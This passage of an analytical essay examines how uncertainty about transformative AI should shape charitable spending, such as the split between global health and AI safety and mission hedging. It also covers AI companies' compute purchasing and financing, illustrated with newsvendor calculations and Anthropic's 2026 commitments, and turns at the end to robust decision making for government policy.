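|---|---|
| Nothing | $75 million |
| Nothing or $150 million, equally likely | $97 million |
| $75 million for certain | $112.5 million |
| $150 million for certain | $150 million |

The uncertain donation is worth $75 million on average, but it justifies less early spending than a certain $75 million would. An extra dollar will matter much more if the donation doesn't come, and in that case early spending would leave the foundation with little money.

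Coefficient thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero. But a shortfall would do more harm than a windfall of the same size would do good. So spending faster is still right in the example, though the increase should be smaller than the average forecast suggests.

The range of possible funding is also very wide. Coefficient describes future donations as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health and wellbeing. For example, $300 billion of assets, a 20 per cent share for philanthropy and a 10 per cent share for health would give $6 billion. Health would receive $750 million if all three numbers were half as large, and $48 billion if all three were twice as large.

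Charities also need time to plan, hire staff and move into new regions before they can use large sums well, which is another reason to give early. So Coefficient wants to seed health funds that could each absorb at least $100 million from other donors over the next several years. This investment would be partly wasted if those donors never appeared.

### How AI changes the timing

Berger and Reid have different timelines for transformative AI, but both support spending faster. They and Good Ventures generally expect that AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need less aid. Health money spent later would then do less good. If there were a catastrophe instead, later aid would be worthless.

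Suppose that no other donors exist and that *q* is the chance that AI makes later aid worthless. As in the household's simplest case, a foundation with $200 million should then spend

$200 million / (2 − *q*)

in the first period. That is $100 million if *q* is zero, $105 million if it is 10 per cent and $133 million if it is 50 per cent. Colleagues who disagree fivefold about the probability would both want to spend more than half the money early, but would still disagree about $28 million.

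The formula leaves out futures where AI makes later aid more valuable. If AI automated the jobs that poor countries rely on, those countries would have less tax revenue and more people in need. New medicines could also make later aid more valuable, because a dollar spent delivering a malaria cure in 2035 might save more lives than a dollar spent on bed nets now. A 20 per cent chance that AI doubles the value of later aid would cancel a 20 per cent chance that AI makes it worthless.

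Coefficient says AI's implications are "more nuanced" for its health work than for its safety work. The case for spending early is strongest for people who think transformative AI would bring either widely shared wealth or catastrophe, and weakest for those who think it would make poor countries poorer. The household deciding how much to save faced the same problem.

### Whether to split the money at all

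The funding bar applies to health grants and cannot be used to decide how much money should go to AI safety. Suppose transformative AI will arrive soon with probability *p*. Each dollar spent on AI safety does *a* units of good if transformative AI arrives soon and none otherwise. Each dollar spent on health does *b* units of good if transformative AI does not arrive soon and none if it does.

If returns are proportional, so that twice the money always does twice the good, a dollar for safety has an expected value of *pa* and a dollar for health has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*b*. The foundation should give everything to the cause with the higher expected value. With *p* at 30 per cent and *b* at 1, that is health if *a* is 2 (0.7 against 0.6) and safety if *a* is 3 (0.9 against 0.7), so a modest change in one very uncertain estimate moves the entire budget.

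Now suppose the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money does twice the good. If *s* is the share that goes to AI safety, the expected good is

*pa*√*s* + (1 − *p*)*b*√(1 − *s*).

This is largest where the last dollar does equal good in both causes:

*pa*/√*s* = (1 − *p*)*b*/√(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = (*pa*)² / ((*pa*)² + ((1 − *p*)*b*)²).

The AI share now rises only from 42 to 62 per cent when *a* goes from 2 to 3. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of diminishing returns.

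| Good done by ten times the money | AI share if *a* is 2 | AI share if *a* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (proportional returns) | 0% | 100% |
| 7.9 times | 18% | 93% |
| 4.7 times | 39% | 68% |
| 3.2 times (square-root returns) | 42% | 62% |
| 2 times | 45% | 59% |

Diminishing returns also reduce the loss from a wrong estimate. With square-root returns, a foundation that plans for an *a* of 2 when the true figure is 3 loses only 2 per cent of the good it could have done. Giving everything to health would lose 39 per cent. Its staff can therefore disagree about how effective AI safety grants are and still agree on a budget that none of them thinks is far wrong.

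### How quickly returns diminish

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then an executive at Open Philanthropy, guessed that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He noted that returns are much closer to proportional for some causes, such as giving cash to poor people.

If Karnofsky's guess applied to Coefficient's AI safety budget between 2024 and 2026, six times the money would do about 1.7 times the good. The last dollar spent in 2026 would do 29 per cent as much good as the last dollar spent in 2024. For the two to do equal good, safety grants would have to have become about three and a half times as valuable for other reasons. That is possible, because the field has more capable organisations than it did, some research needs expensive computing power, and many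 people now think transformative AI is more likely to arrive soon.

Returns seem to decline more slowly in global health, based on GiveWell's numbers. GiveWell lowered its threshold by a quarter as its yearly grants rose from $418 million towards an expected $1 billion. If the extra money alone caused that drop and the trend continued, ten times the money would do about 4.7 times the good. But GiveWell also increased its research staff from 38 to 79 over two years, and cuts in foreign aid left more good programmes without money. Both changes gave it more good grants to choose from, so returns on a fixed set of programmes would probably diminish faster.

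Some critics argue that even the largest donors are too small to face diminishing returns. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025. That is about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the world economy. On this view, the top row of the table applies, and a funder that wants to do the most good should fund only one cause.

Part of global health does have room for very large sums. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (October 2026) says the charity, which buys bed nets, could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years. It has raised about $1.1 billion to date. If the new nets did as much good as those already bought, even Coefficient could spend heavily on them without lowering its cost-effectiveness bar.

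However, returns diminish within a particular field, so a foundation's spending should be compared with the size of that field, not the world economy. A billion dollars is a lot of money for AI safety, which has few experienced researchers and few people who can lead a new organisation. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its AI work. Returns can also diminish for charities that are able to absorb more money, since a sensible malaria programme starts where the disease kills the most children and then expands to places where it kills fewer. GiveWell lowered its threshold and Coefficient halved its bar as they expected to have more money to give. The critics are right about someone giving $1,000, which is too little to exhaust the opportunities in any cause, but the evidence is against them for a donor giving billions.

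### The case for worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving calls its policy of spending on several causes "worldview diversification". It uses "worldview" more broadly than Narayanan and Kapoor do, to include moral values and standards of evidence as well as beliefs about the world. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: one favours measurable help for people alive today, especially the poorest; one concentrates on preventing global catastrophes; one values scientific and technological progress; and one gives moral weight to animals.

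Coefficient mainly argues that these worldviews have no common scale. Someone who cares mostly about future generations and someone who cares mostly about people alive today could agree on every fact and still rank the same two grants differently. Coefficient therefore divides money roughly according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that the result will not be the best by any single standard. It admits that this position is controversial in philosophy.

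The argument applies only partly to AI. When transformative AI will arrive is a factual question, and a foundation can put its probability estimate into the formula above. The moral question is how much weight to give future people who would never exist if a catastrophe happened. A 30 per cent credence in transformative AI is a reason to split money between the two causes only if returns diminish, but moral disagreement might be a reason to split it even if they don't.

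Diminishing returns are a separate reason to divide the money. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one of which offers five times as much good per dollar as each of the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10 units, while dividing the money equally yields 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating would be better only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others.

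Some differences could be that large. Karnofsky calculated that campaigns to free hens from cages would do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charity if a year of a hen's life mattered as much as a year of a person's, and no good at all if hens' suffering didn't matter. A person who thought protecting the long-term future had a comparable advantage would put nearly everything into AI safety, even if they thought transformative AI was unlikely to come soon. Karnofsky replies that the stakes in such calculations are so uncertain that he treats the leading worldviews as roughly equal in expected value. Readers who trust the calculations more than he does have good reason to concentrate their funding on one cause.

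Karnofsky also argues from fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever became rich should support everyone's most important causes. On his estimate of diminishing returns, a cause that received a tenth of the money would still achieve half of what it would with all of it. The rich person would therefore do a great deal of good by other people's standards while giving up a moderate amount by their own.

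Working in several causes also has option value. A funder that has spent ten years building an AI team can expand it quickly when transformative AI is forecast to arrive sooner, as Coefficient did in 2026. A health funder that had always ignored AI would first have to find people who understood it.

Berger and Reid agreed on the $1 billion but disagree about how much diversification should count. Berger sees modest value in balancing Coefficient's riskier policy and research grants with GiveWell's safe, well-tested programmes. Reid thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for the benefits.

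Donors can also split money out of caution, even when returns are proportional. In the example with an *a* of 3, giving everything to health would forgo 3 units of good per dollar if AI arrived soon, while giving everything to safety would forgo 1 unit if it didn't. A foundation that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would give 75 per cent to safety, whatever the probability of early arrival. Relying on regret alone is hard to defend in a charity. A child protected from malaria benefits just as much whether or not the foundation's other grants succeed, and a foundation that ignored probabilities would spend as much on safety when early arrival was very unlikely as when it was likely.

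On the Effective Altruism Forum, Eric Dalva called the $1 billion for GiveWell a mistake because he expects money spent on AI, biosecurity and several other causes to do much more good over ten years. Other users replied that Good Ventures had more money than before and was increasing all its budgets, so the health grants were not taking money from AI safety. This reply is convincing for 2026, but there is still a trade-off over a longer period, because Good Ventures could save money meant for GiveWell and spend it on AI in 2028.

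Saving that dollar would make sense only if Coefficient could use it well later. Grants to GiveWell take little staff time, but each large AI safety grant needs people who can judge research and help create organisations. If Coefficient is short of staff but not of money, it can fund GiveWell generously without slowing its AI work. Individual donors don't have this staffing problem, and Karnofsky thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

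### Owning shares that pay when money is needed

A foundation also has to decide how to invest money it hasn't yet spent. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), Brigitte Roth Tran proposed mission hedging, in which a foundation owns more shares than usual in companies whose success would make its mission more urgent. Institutional Investor's *Why endowments and foundations should invest in bad companies* gives the example of a foundation that fights lung cancer, which might buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money when more people need help.

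Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". It suits a charity with one clear opponent, such as climate change, but not a university.

AI shares could play the same role for a foundation concerned with AI risk. Suppose it has $100 million and sees a 30 per cent chance that AI advances quickly. AI shares double in value if that happens and lose 43 per cent if it doesn't, while other shares keep their value either way. Each investment is then worth $100 million on average. The table shows the expected good each produces, counting a dollar spent in the slow future as one unit.

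| Good a dollar does if AI advances quickly | Expected good from other shares | Expected good from AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 160 million | 220 million |
| 1 unit | 100 million | 100 million |
| Half a unit | 85 million | 70 million |

The top row could describe AI safety, where rapid progress makes the work more urgent. AI shares raise the expected good there by more than a third without raising the expected amount of money. The bottom row could describe global health if AI is going to make the world much richer. In that case, AI shares reduce the expected good, because they are worth more when people need less help. A foundation that funds both causes should therefore judge its investments separately for each.

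The hedge is weaker if other AI safety donors own the same shares. When AI companies boom, those donors all get richer and quickly fund the best safety projects. An extra dollar might then do only one unit of good instead of three, and the advantage in the top row would disappear.

The gains also have to come early enough, as with the household's bet against bonds. A safety organisation needs years to hire researchers and produce results, so money that arrives in the last few months of an AI boom may achieve little. Spending on safety now can therefore be better than holding even a well-chosen hedge.

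Coefficient receives shares when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient will normally donate these shares to the malaria charity straight away. The aim is to keep its AI policy work independent by ensuring that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in those companies. This is the opposite of a hedge, because it sends gains from AI shares to a cause that may need the money less if AI succeeds. But policymakers might well distrust advice on regulating AI from a funder whose fortune rose with AI shares, and that distrust could harm its AI policy work more than the returns from keeping the shares would help.

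### When donors and causes depend on the same shares

AI safety organisations already depend heavily on the wealth of the industry they study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that the field's biggest individual donors are heavily exposed to AI shares, as are the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher, if anything.

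Another of his respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable in that world. This is the logic of mission hedging in reverse. If the companies collapsed because AI had stopped improving, safety work would be less urgent and need less funding.

A crash could also have other causes. Chen mentions the possibility that the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Competition could also cut AI companies' profits without slowing their research. In either case, donors who own Anthropic shares would lose money while powerful AI continued to advance and safety organisations still needed support.

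Global health has no such protection, because a crash in AI shares wouldn't reduce the number of children malaria kills. Suppose a programme has grown to $100 million a year and gets 60 per cent of its income from people with AI fortunes. If their shares fell by 80 per cent and they cut their giving in proportion, the programme would be left with $52 million. One of Chen's respondents had the impression from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but didn't know whether they were right. If they are, other donors and governments would probably give less too.

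Coefficient wants the health field to depend less on any single funder. That would help if one donor lost interest, but it would help much less if the new donors all owned shares in the same few companies and those shares crashed. A charity would be safer adding one donor whose money came from farming than adding five whose money came from Anthropic.

Good Ventures could reduce this risk by selling some of its AI-related assets and putting enough in safer investments to cover its commitments to GiveWell through 2028. It could keep more exposure to AI in the part of the fortune meant for AI safety. Charities can also protect themselves by spending the surge in funding first on things that remain useful if funding falls, such as catch-up vaccinations, and by taking on permanent costs only as the expected donors begin to give.

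## Companies deciding how much computing power to buy

The AI fortunes that charities now rely on depend partly on how well AI companies predict demand for computing power. The companies usually have to order it a year or two ahead, and they turn customers away if they order too little and can go bankrupt if they order too much.

### Why strong belief is not enough

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how he handles this problem. He expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners. He gave this a 90 per cent chance within ten years, and later raised that to 95 or 99 per cent. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

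Patel asked why someone who believed this wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei answered that he was less sure when the revenue would arrive. Once such AI exists, he thought, it might take another year or two, or possibly even five, to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. New drugs still have to go through trials and regulatory approval, and large firms need time to approve new software and roll it out.

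Two uncertain delays in a row make the date of the revenue much less certain than the technology. Suppose a company is sure that such AI will arrive by 2029, with a 50 per cent chance of 2027, 30 per cent of 2028 and 20 per cent of 2029. It gives a 50 per cent chance that the revenue follows one year later, 30 per cent two years later and 20 per cent later still. The chance that the revenue has arrived by 2028 is then

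0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 per cent,

and the chance that it has arrived by 2029 is

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 55 per cent.

The company has no doubts about the technology, but it is only moderately confident that it will be able to pay a bill due in 2029.

Amodei illustrated the danger with Anthropic's own growth. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could have ordered computing power costing $1 trillion a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to "even $800 billion", he said, "no hedge on earth" could prevent bankruptcy.

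| Growth each year | Revenue at end of 2026 | Revenue at end of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| 8.9-fold | $89 billion | About $800 billion | About $200 billion |
| Fivefold | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Threefold | $30 billion | $90 billion | $910 billion |

Growth about a tenth slower than expected would have left Anthropic short by some 20 times its revenue at the start of the period.

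The example is extreme because the company spends all its expected revenue on computing. In practice, Anthropic keeps a margin. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would need only about $500 billion of computing, and could easily pay for it if revenue came to $800 billion. With fivefold growth, it would still be $250 billion short.

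Patel objected that a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could do AI research or start its own companies. Amodei replied that spending $1 trillion a year on computing instead of $300 billion would bring some gain, but that a company had to survive to benefit. He added that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would be several trillion dollars a year by 2029. So the industry can prepare for very powerful AI even if no single company risks its survival to do so.

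Patel also said that Anthropic was spending like a company that expected trillions in revenue ten years from now. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to imagine that the industry wouldn't have trillions in revenue before 2030. But Patel was right that it is difficult to tell what a company expects from what it spends. A company that expects powerful AI in 2028 but fears a slow market may order about as much computing power as one that doubts the technology.

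### The newsvendor rule

A newspaper seller has the same problem on a small scale. The seller orders papers before knowing how many people will want one, and can't sell yesterday's papers. An extra copy is worth ordering as long as the likely gain from selling it exceeds the likely loss from being stuck with it. The best order is the one where

chance that demand falls short of capacity = cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a spare unit).

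If a newspaper costs the seller £1 and sells for £3, each missed sale costs £2 of profit and each unsold copy costs £1. The seller should order enough copies to have a two-thirds chance of some being left over.

Suppose an AI company must order computing power a year in advance. It estimates a 25 per cent chance that customers will need $50 billion of computing, a 30 per cent chance of $100 billion, a 25 per cent chance of $200 billion and a 20 per cent chance of $400 billion. The table shows its profit in billions of dollars if each dollar of computing that customers use brings in $2 or $3 of revenue.

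| Computing ordered | Expected profit at $2 | Profit at $2 if demand is lowest | Expected profit at $3 | Profit at $3 if demand is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | **75** | 0 | 162.5 | 50 |
| 200 | 65 | −100 | **197.5** | −50 |
| 400 | −55 | −300 | 117.5 | −250 |

If each dollar of computing brings in $2 of revenue when used, a missing dollar of computing costs the company $1 of profit and a spare one also costs $1. The company should therefore buy until it has a 50 per cent chance of having enough, which here means ordering $100 billion, well below the average forecast of $172.5 billion. Ordering $400 billion would make sense only if the company thought demand had at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching that level in that particular year. If each dollar brings in $3, the threshold rises to 67 per cent and the best order is $200 billion.

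A modest chance of enormous demand therefore does little to change how much the company should order. If the company raised its highest demand estimate from $400 billion to $4 trillion but kept the probability at 20 per cent, it should still order $100 billion at $2.

### The risk of ruin

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, which suits a newspaper seller who places thousands of small orders and can make up for a bad morning the next day. It suits a company less well if one bad order for computing power could bankrupt it.

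At $3 of revenue, ordering $200 billion instead of $100 billion raises the expected profit by $35 billion. It also brings a 25 per cent chance of losing $50 billion. If that loss would destroy the company, the larger order is worthwhile only if everything the company might earn afterwards is worth less than

$35 billion / 0.25 = $140 billion.

A leading AI company is worth far more than that. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) gave an estimated value of $1.3 trillion for Anthropic ahead of its flotation. With that much to lose, an extra $35 billion of expected profit would justify at most a 2.7 per cent chance of ruin.

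Long contracts increase the danger. If demand stayed low, a five-year contract would turn the $50 billion loss into a $250 billion loss. The danger also accumulates because AI companies have to decide every year how much to order. A company that accepts a 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy each year has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years.

Buying too little can also ruin a company if its rivals use their computing power to build better models. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. But a company that has bought too little can usually see the shortage coming and rent more at a higher price, while one that has committed to buying too much still has to pay for it.

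### Companies that can survive a mistake

The largest technology companies have other income to rely on, and they are spending much more. In February, Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). By October, Amazon's plan had grown to about $220 billion, Alphabet's to up to $205 billion and Meta's to up to $145 billion, while Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, October 2026).

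Executives at these companies argue that spending too little is the greater risk. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors so in July 2024. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in spending too little.

The newsvendor rule shows why this can be sensible without a strong belief in transformative AI. Suppose a large company has the same forecast as the one in the table and earns $2 of revenue per dollar of computing. For each dollar of computing it lacks, it loses $1 of profit on AI and another $2 because customers also take their searches or cloud business elsewhere. It can recover half the cost of spare computing by using it for advertising or renting it out. It should then buy until the chance of having enough reaches

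3 / (3 + 0.5) = 0.86, or 86 per cent.

The larger company would order $400 billion of computing power, four times as much as the smaller company, even though both have the same forecast. So capital spending is a poor guide to what executives believe about AI timelines.

The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on operations and investment than they took in. They can borrow to cover the difference, but the longer it lasts, the less money they have to absorb a mistake. They also can't simply stop spending, because the $3 trillion, a Bloomberg count that includes Oracle, covers future spending that the companies have already promised, including leases of up to 30 years.

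OpenAI has no such income from older businesses, but in 2025 it announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic planned at least ten over the next few years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026). At Amodei's cost estimate, 30 gigawatts would come to $300 billion to $450 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue in February was just over $25 billion. Amodei told Patel that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". Much about OpenAI's deals remains unclear, so it may be more able to scale back than the announced total suggests.

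Apple made the opposite choice. Its annual report shows capital spending of about $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its own AI models on Google's. Apple will have few empty data centres if AI disappoints, but if AI becomes extremely valuable, it will depend on a competitor and may have to pay it much more. Apple can wait because most of its income comes from selling devices, which can run another company's AI.

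### What caution cost Anthropic

Anthropic soon ran short of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that by April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power.

OpenAI was also short of computing power, despite its larger plans. Tech Brew (2026) reported that it dropped its Sora video model, partly to free computing power, and set new daily limits for some subscribers. The head of one cloud company said that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. So Anthropic would probably have had some shortage even if it had been bolder.

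In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, and doubled some of its customers' usage limits. In July, it made a deal to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In August, Kobie (2026) reported a $45 billion deal with the cloud company Nscale for 460 megawatts over six years. That is about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, a little above the top of the range Amodei had given in February. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, Anthropic had not expected so much demand for its coding and office tools.

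Anthropic's accounts for July to September are the best evidence of what the delay cost. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

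If short-term computing cost 50 per cent more than long-term computing, about $1.7 billion of the $5 billion was the extra cost of ordering late. If it cost twice as much, the extra cost was $2.5 billion. A premium of 13 per cent would account for the whole operating loss. But even $2.5 billion a quarter is $10 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the company's estimated value, which is a low price for insurance against bankruptcy.

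The cost of the shortage could be larger if it also drove customers away. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But there are several other explanations for the slowdown. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors'.

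With hindsight, Anthropic should have ordered more. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year. If revenue grows by another 47 per cent in the fourth quarter, it will reach about $100 billion a year, the tenfold growth Amodei was unwilling to rely on. But the original decision wasn't a mistake, because Anthropic could correct an order that was too small, and in February it had much less revenue to help it survive one that was too large.

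### How much Anthropic is risking now

By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion on computing power through 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year from 30 September 2026. That bill alone would exceed Anthropic's revenue for the year if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay that year's bill twice.

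The company expects about $452 billion of the total to come before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $117 billion a year after the first year. To keep earning $2 for every dollar it spends on computing, it would need about $235 billion of revenue a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. This is close to what Amodei said in February, that he was buying enough computing power to support hundreds of billions in revenue, but not trillions. Anthropic is relying on AI becoming very valuable, but not on a country of geniuses arriving by a particular date.

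Anthropic has promised to spend much more on computing than its customers have promised to spend with it. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which would pay for less than two months of the coming year's computing. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, which passes some of the risk to them.

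### Contracts that limit the loss

A company can also reduce the risk by paying for the right to cancel. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. If demand had collapsed, Anthropic would have owed about $3.75 billion after giving notice, instead of nearly $45 billion over the full term. But SpaceX could cancel too, and would be most tempted to when computing was scarce and Anthropic needed it most.

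Flexible capacity costs more, so a company should use it only for demand that may not appear. Long-term computing is worth buying as long as

chance of needing it > long-term price / short-term price.

If short-term computing costs 50 per cent more, the company in the table should sign long contracts only for capacity it has at least a 67 per cent chance of needing. Those contracts still come to $100 billion, but the company can now rent more if demand is higher. This raises its expected profit at $2 from $75 billion to $117.5 billion and makes its worst result no worse. The plan fails if there is nothing left to rent, as nearly happened in 2026.

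Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in commitments on 2 November, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company could therefore avoid up to 24 per cent of the total if things went badly. It is also replacing short-term computing with its own dedicated data centres, including leases that will cost $125.2 billion over five years. This will lower its costs if demand holds up, but make it harder to cut back if demand falls.

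### Who pays if demand never comes

With a lease, Anthropic is still bound by its promises, but someone else puts up the money and may lose it if Anthropic can't pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how this works for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips.

Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for this one deal. It buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so if the project stopped partway, the amount they had lent would be roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

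The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the sale, guarantees much of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Holders of $30 billion of senior debt have first claim on the proceeds, and Broadcom covers their remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion. Holders of the other $4.5 billion are repaid after them and have no guarantee, but receive 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the senior debt.

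If Anthropic defaulted just after the last stage and the equipment sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would receive all of that and another $15 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the equipment sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion.

The data centres that house such chips have similar arrangements. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build space that Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. Together, these deals let Anthropic secure nearly $50 billion of infrastructure that it had planned when its revenue was below $9 billion a year.

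Moving the risk to others can also lead a company to buy more computing power. If suppliers and lenders bore half the loss on spare computing, the company in the table would raise its order at $2 from $100 billion to $200 billion. Its own position would look safer, but the total loss would be greater if demand were low.

Resale protects lenders well if one AI company fails while the others thrive, because its rivals would want the chips. But if transformative AI takes ten years longer than the whole industry expects, resale would offer little protection, because many companies would be selling similar equipment at once to few buyers, and newer chips would soon make it obsolete. Broadcom and its financial partners want to fund more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Spreading money across several of these deals would protect a lender if one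 company failed, but not if transformative AI came late.

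## European and British policies tested against several AI futures

An AI company can judge its orders for computing power by profit, and it usually learns within a year or two whether it bought too much. Governments have a harder problem because their policies can take a decade to work, and the ministers, parliaments and countries that have to agree on them hold different forecasts and want different things. Some analysts in Europe and Britain have therefore looked for policies that do acceptably well whichever forecast is right.

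### Starting with the plan instead of the forecast

Policymakers usually ask for a forecast first and then choose the policy that suits it. This works well when the forecast is accurate and everybody accepts it. Otherwise, argue Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, people either quarrel over the forecast and do nothing, or adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Their alternative is robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, the American research organisation whose staff have also proposed a United States strategy meant to work whenever AGI arrives. It runs the usual analysis backward:

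1. Propose a plan, and agree on its goals and on what would count as failure.
2. Test the plan in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, usually with a computer model.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Revise the plan, weigh the cost of the changes against the protection they give, and test it again.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, went through these steps. In 2005, it planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. The plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

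Costs rose enough to count as a failure only if rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, less of the rain soaked through to the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water supplies more than expected. The agency could concentrate on that combination. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting if it grew too large, was alone enough to cut the failures to about 30. The agency also decided to expand recycling and store more water for dry years, which left 25. A longer list of measures would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

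Some of the agency's customers doubted that the climate was changing, but they could still support the revised plan. This is the method's main attraction for AI policy, where people who expect superintelligence in 2028 have to share a budget with people who don't expect it at all.

Another RAND study shows how a forecast can depend on a hidden assumption. In 2007, the United States Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies predicted that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the likelihood of a large attack and the generosity of a future Congress mattered most. If the agencies had assumed almost any level of generosity above zero, they would have reached the opposite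 conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

### Three plans and two futures

A small example shows what robustness means and what a government gives up to get it. Suppose the government can ignore transformative AI, prepare for it in stages, or prepare all-out. The table lists each plan's score if transformative AI arrives early and if it never arrives. Regret, as before, is how far a plan's score falls below the best plan's score in the same future.

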